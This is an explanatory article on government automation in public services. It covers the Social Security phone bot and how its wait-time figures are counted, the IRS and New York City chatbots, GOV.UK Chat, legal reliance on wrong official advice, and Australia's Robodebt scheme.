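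AARP made about 25 test calls in 2025. The bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website and invited the tester to hang up, and the agency would probably have counted a caller who did so as served.

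Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that when a client asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the bot talked about a retirement programme for railway workers. It cut off other clients because it had registered their questions as answered. KFF Health News also heard from people who got standard replies unrelated to their questions. Such accounts don't establish how often the bot fails, and Dama said it had improved dramatically since its launch.

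The Social Security Administration has a reason to send more people to the bot. Its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists serving more phone customers through self-service as part of a performance goal, which managers can meet whether or not callers get what they need.

### How the agency counts waiting time

The agency's main measure is the average time callers spend on hold before an employee answers. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the agency offers to call them back. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes.

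In fiscal 2025, the published average wait on the Social Security Administration's (SSA) phone line was 15 minutes. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that 23.8 million callers received a callback, after an average of 109 minutes, while 9.3 million stayed on hold until someone answered. Including the time until the callback, people waited an average of about an hour and a half to speak to an employee. Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than staying on hold, because people can do other things. But they still had to keep the phone nearby, and the agency cancelled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day.

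The published average also excludes callers who hung up while on hold or whose callbacks failed. These callers had waited an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month.

The agency published some of these figures on its website until July 2025, when it removed most of them. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Seeing a two-hour wait may deter someone from calling, but without the figures, people can't tell when to call or whether the service is improving.

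Bisignano later told lawmakers that waits had fallen by 89 per cent, from 42 minutes to under five, according to the Office of Rep. Larson. But 42 minutes was the average for the worst month of fiscal 2024, and waits had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024. Comparing whole years is fairer and still shows a large improvement. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that the average wait fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 in fiscal 2026.

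### Did automation shorten the waits?

The next table uses Social Security Administration figures to compare calls in the seven months from October to April. Local offices have their own phone numbers.

| Calls | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| National number: received | 48.2 million | 48.3 million |
| National number: served by employees | 16.3 million | 22.9 million |
| National number: served by automation | 6.7 million | 13.2 million |
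| National number: not served | 25.2 million | 12.2 million |
| Local offices: served by employees | 14.7 million | 11.8 million |
| Local offices: served by automation | 0 | 5.7 million |

Unserved calls to the national number fell by half, although about as many people called. Employees handled half of the additional calls served. In July 2025, the agency began assigning about 1,000 local-office staff a day to the national number, and the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Government Executive (2025) reports that the agency reassigned the first 500 without notice, while publicly emphasising automation and callbacks.

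These employees can't serve visitors or do their other work on the days they answer the national number. The agency told the auditors it had seen no major problems in local offices, but the auditors didn't check this. Visitors' average wait in those offices fell from 30 minutes to 21, possibly in part because many more of them now have appointments. The figure doesn't include the days or weeks they wait for an appointment.

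Across both kinds of phone line, employees served 3.6 million more calls than two years earlier, and automation served 12.1 million more. If the automated answers were useful, automation accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. If they were useful only half the time in both years, the number of calls in which someone got help still rose by 28 per cent. If they were never useful, it rose by 12 per cent. The agency handled these calls with 15 per cent fewer permanent staff.

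That is good evidence that the phone service improved, but only part of the improvement came from AI. The new phone system could also hold more calls at once, so fewer people got a busy signal. The SSA Office of the Inspector General attributes the improvement to both the new system and staffing changes.

The Social Security Administration says better service has saved the public nearly 40 million hours of waiting, but its published averages support a smaller figure. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 22.9 million callers spent an average of about 26 minutes less on hold than two years earlier, and 16.9 million visitors waited an average of nine minutes less. That comes to about 12 million hours saved, or 21 million over a full year at the same rate.

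Waits have since become much shorter. In July 2026, the average was 0.6 minutes, according to an agency statement in the Cibola Citizen. The agency offers callbacks only when the expected wait exceeds five minutes, so most callers that month probably got through quickly. By the end of fiscal 2026, automation was handling 40 per cent of calls. The agency still needs to find out how many of those callers got the right answer.

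### Bots that give tax, business and general advice

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began using voice bots for simple questions in 2022. In September 2023, it announced that its voice and chat bots had helped more than 13 million taxpayers avoid a wait and had set up payment agreements worth about $151 million. The payment agreements are more informative because each one is a completed task, while the 13 million may include people who later had to phone.

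New York City's chatbot for business owners shows the danger of fluent but wrong advice. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reported that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with a warning that its answers might be wrong. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to scrap it.

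A warning leaves the business owner to check the answer, but someone who could easily find and understand the law wouldn't have needed the chatbot. When an employer believes a wrong answer about tips, the workers lose money, even though they never used the chatbot or saw the warning.

The British government was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the pages of its main website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70 per cent of users found the answers useful. But the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and a few contained made-up information. The agency kept testing the chatbot with limited groups, and in 2025 the government planned to add it to the GOV.UK app.

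People who ask about a rule usually don't know what it is, so they can find a wrong answer useful. User ratings therefore can't replace a test in which experts check the answers.

### What differs from customer service

Citizens can't switch providers when a government agency serves them badly, as some bank customers would. AARP reports that Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, closed her bank account and couldn't give Social Security the details of her new one. Nobody answered at her local office or on the national number, the callback she requested never came, and she was locked out of the website. Her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

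Citizens may also have less protection than customers when they rely on wrong advice. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot misinformed him. But in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an out-of-date rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court decided that he couldn't recover the money because the law did not authorise the payment. A government bot that gave thousands of people the same wrong answer could leave all of them unable to recover their losses.

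Many official decisions must also come with reasons, so that people can appeal. If an office stops someone's benefit because it thinks they earned too much, they can send in a payslip. But if they are told only that an AI system gave their claim a low score, they don't know what evidence to send. Even if the system is usually right, its mistakes take more work to challenge.

Dama suggests using AI to approve disability claims that clearly meet the standard, but worries about AI deciding by itself that somebody isn't disabled. Her distinction makes sense because a wrong approval costs the government money, while a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without income during an appeal. Using AI only for approvals would save less labour than automating refusals too, because staff would still have to examine the other claims.

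### How Robodebt moved the work to citizens

Robodebt was an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia. It used fixed rules and no AI. Before it, when a person's tax records didn't match the income they had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, staff investigated and could ask the employer for pay records. From 2016, the process worked like this:

1. A computer compared the person's annual income in tax records with what they had told Centrelink each fortnight.
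2. If the figures didn't match, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the income online.
3. To show that the tax figure was misleading, the person had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier.
4. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
5. It recalculated the benefit from this average and demanded repayment of any difference.

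Averaging produced false debts because many people on benefits work for only part of the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first six months, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while she is claiming. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and she has to prove that she owes nothing.

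Centrelink had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. If 20,000 people a week each spent five hours looking for old payslips, they would be doing the work of about 2,600 full-time employees. Centrelink's accounts would not include this work, so its cost per case would seem to have dropped sharply.

In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later agreed to repay or cancel about A$1.8 billion in debts. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

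Better technology would have prevented some of the false debts. An AI system that could read bank statements might have detected when a job ended. But the agency would still have charged people who didn't answer its letter, including those who had moved house or were too ill to reply. To protect them, the agency would have had to drop unanswered cases or investigate them itself.

### Is an imperfect bot better than a long wait?

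Supporters of government bots can point out that the alternative is often no help at all. In fiscal 2025, about 25 million calls to Social Security's national number ended without any service. A bot that works outside office hours and answers some questions correctly may be an improvement.

The longer people would otherwise wait for an employee, the smaller the share of problems a bot has to solve to save them time. The automated part of a Social Security call took an average of 2.6 minutes in mid-2025. If callers try automation first and can then join the same queue, where they wait 50 minutes and talk to an employee for ten, automation saves time on average if it solves more than about 4 per cent of their problems. With the July 2026 wait of 0.6 minutes, it would have to solve about 25 per cent.

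Wrong answers that people believe can cancel out the time a bot saves. With the 50-minute wait, a bot that solves 10 per cent of problems saves an average of 3.4 minutes per caller. But if it also misleads one caller in a hundred, who then spends six hours putting things right, that adds an average of 3.6 minutes per caller. This doesn't count any benefits the misled callers lose.

An average can also hide who gains and who loses. Many of Dama's clients have mental illnesses or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want. They are among the people most likely to depend on a benefit and are also among the least likely to get a good answer from a bot. A bot helps them only if it shortens the queue for an employee and quickly transfers them to one.

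An agency could also spend its money on more staff to answer the phone. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, told AARP that Social Security was struggling so much that it could use AI to improve its service without reducing its staff. Callers who still need a person gain little if the agency cuts staff as fast as automation takes over calls, as with a company's chatbot.
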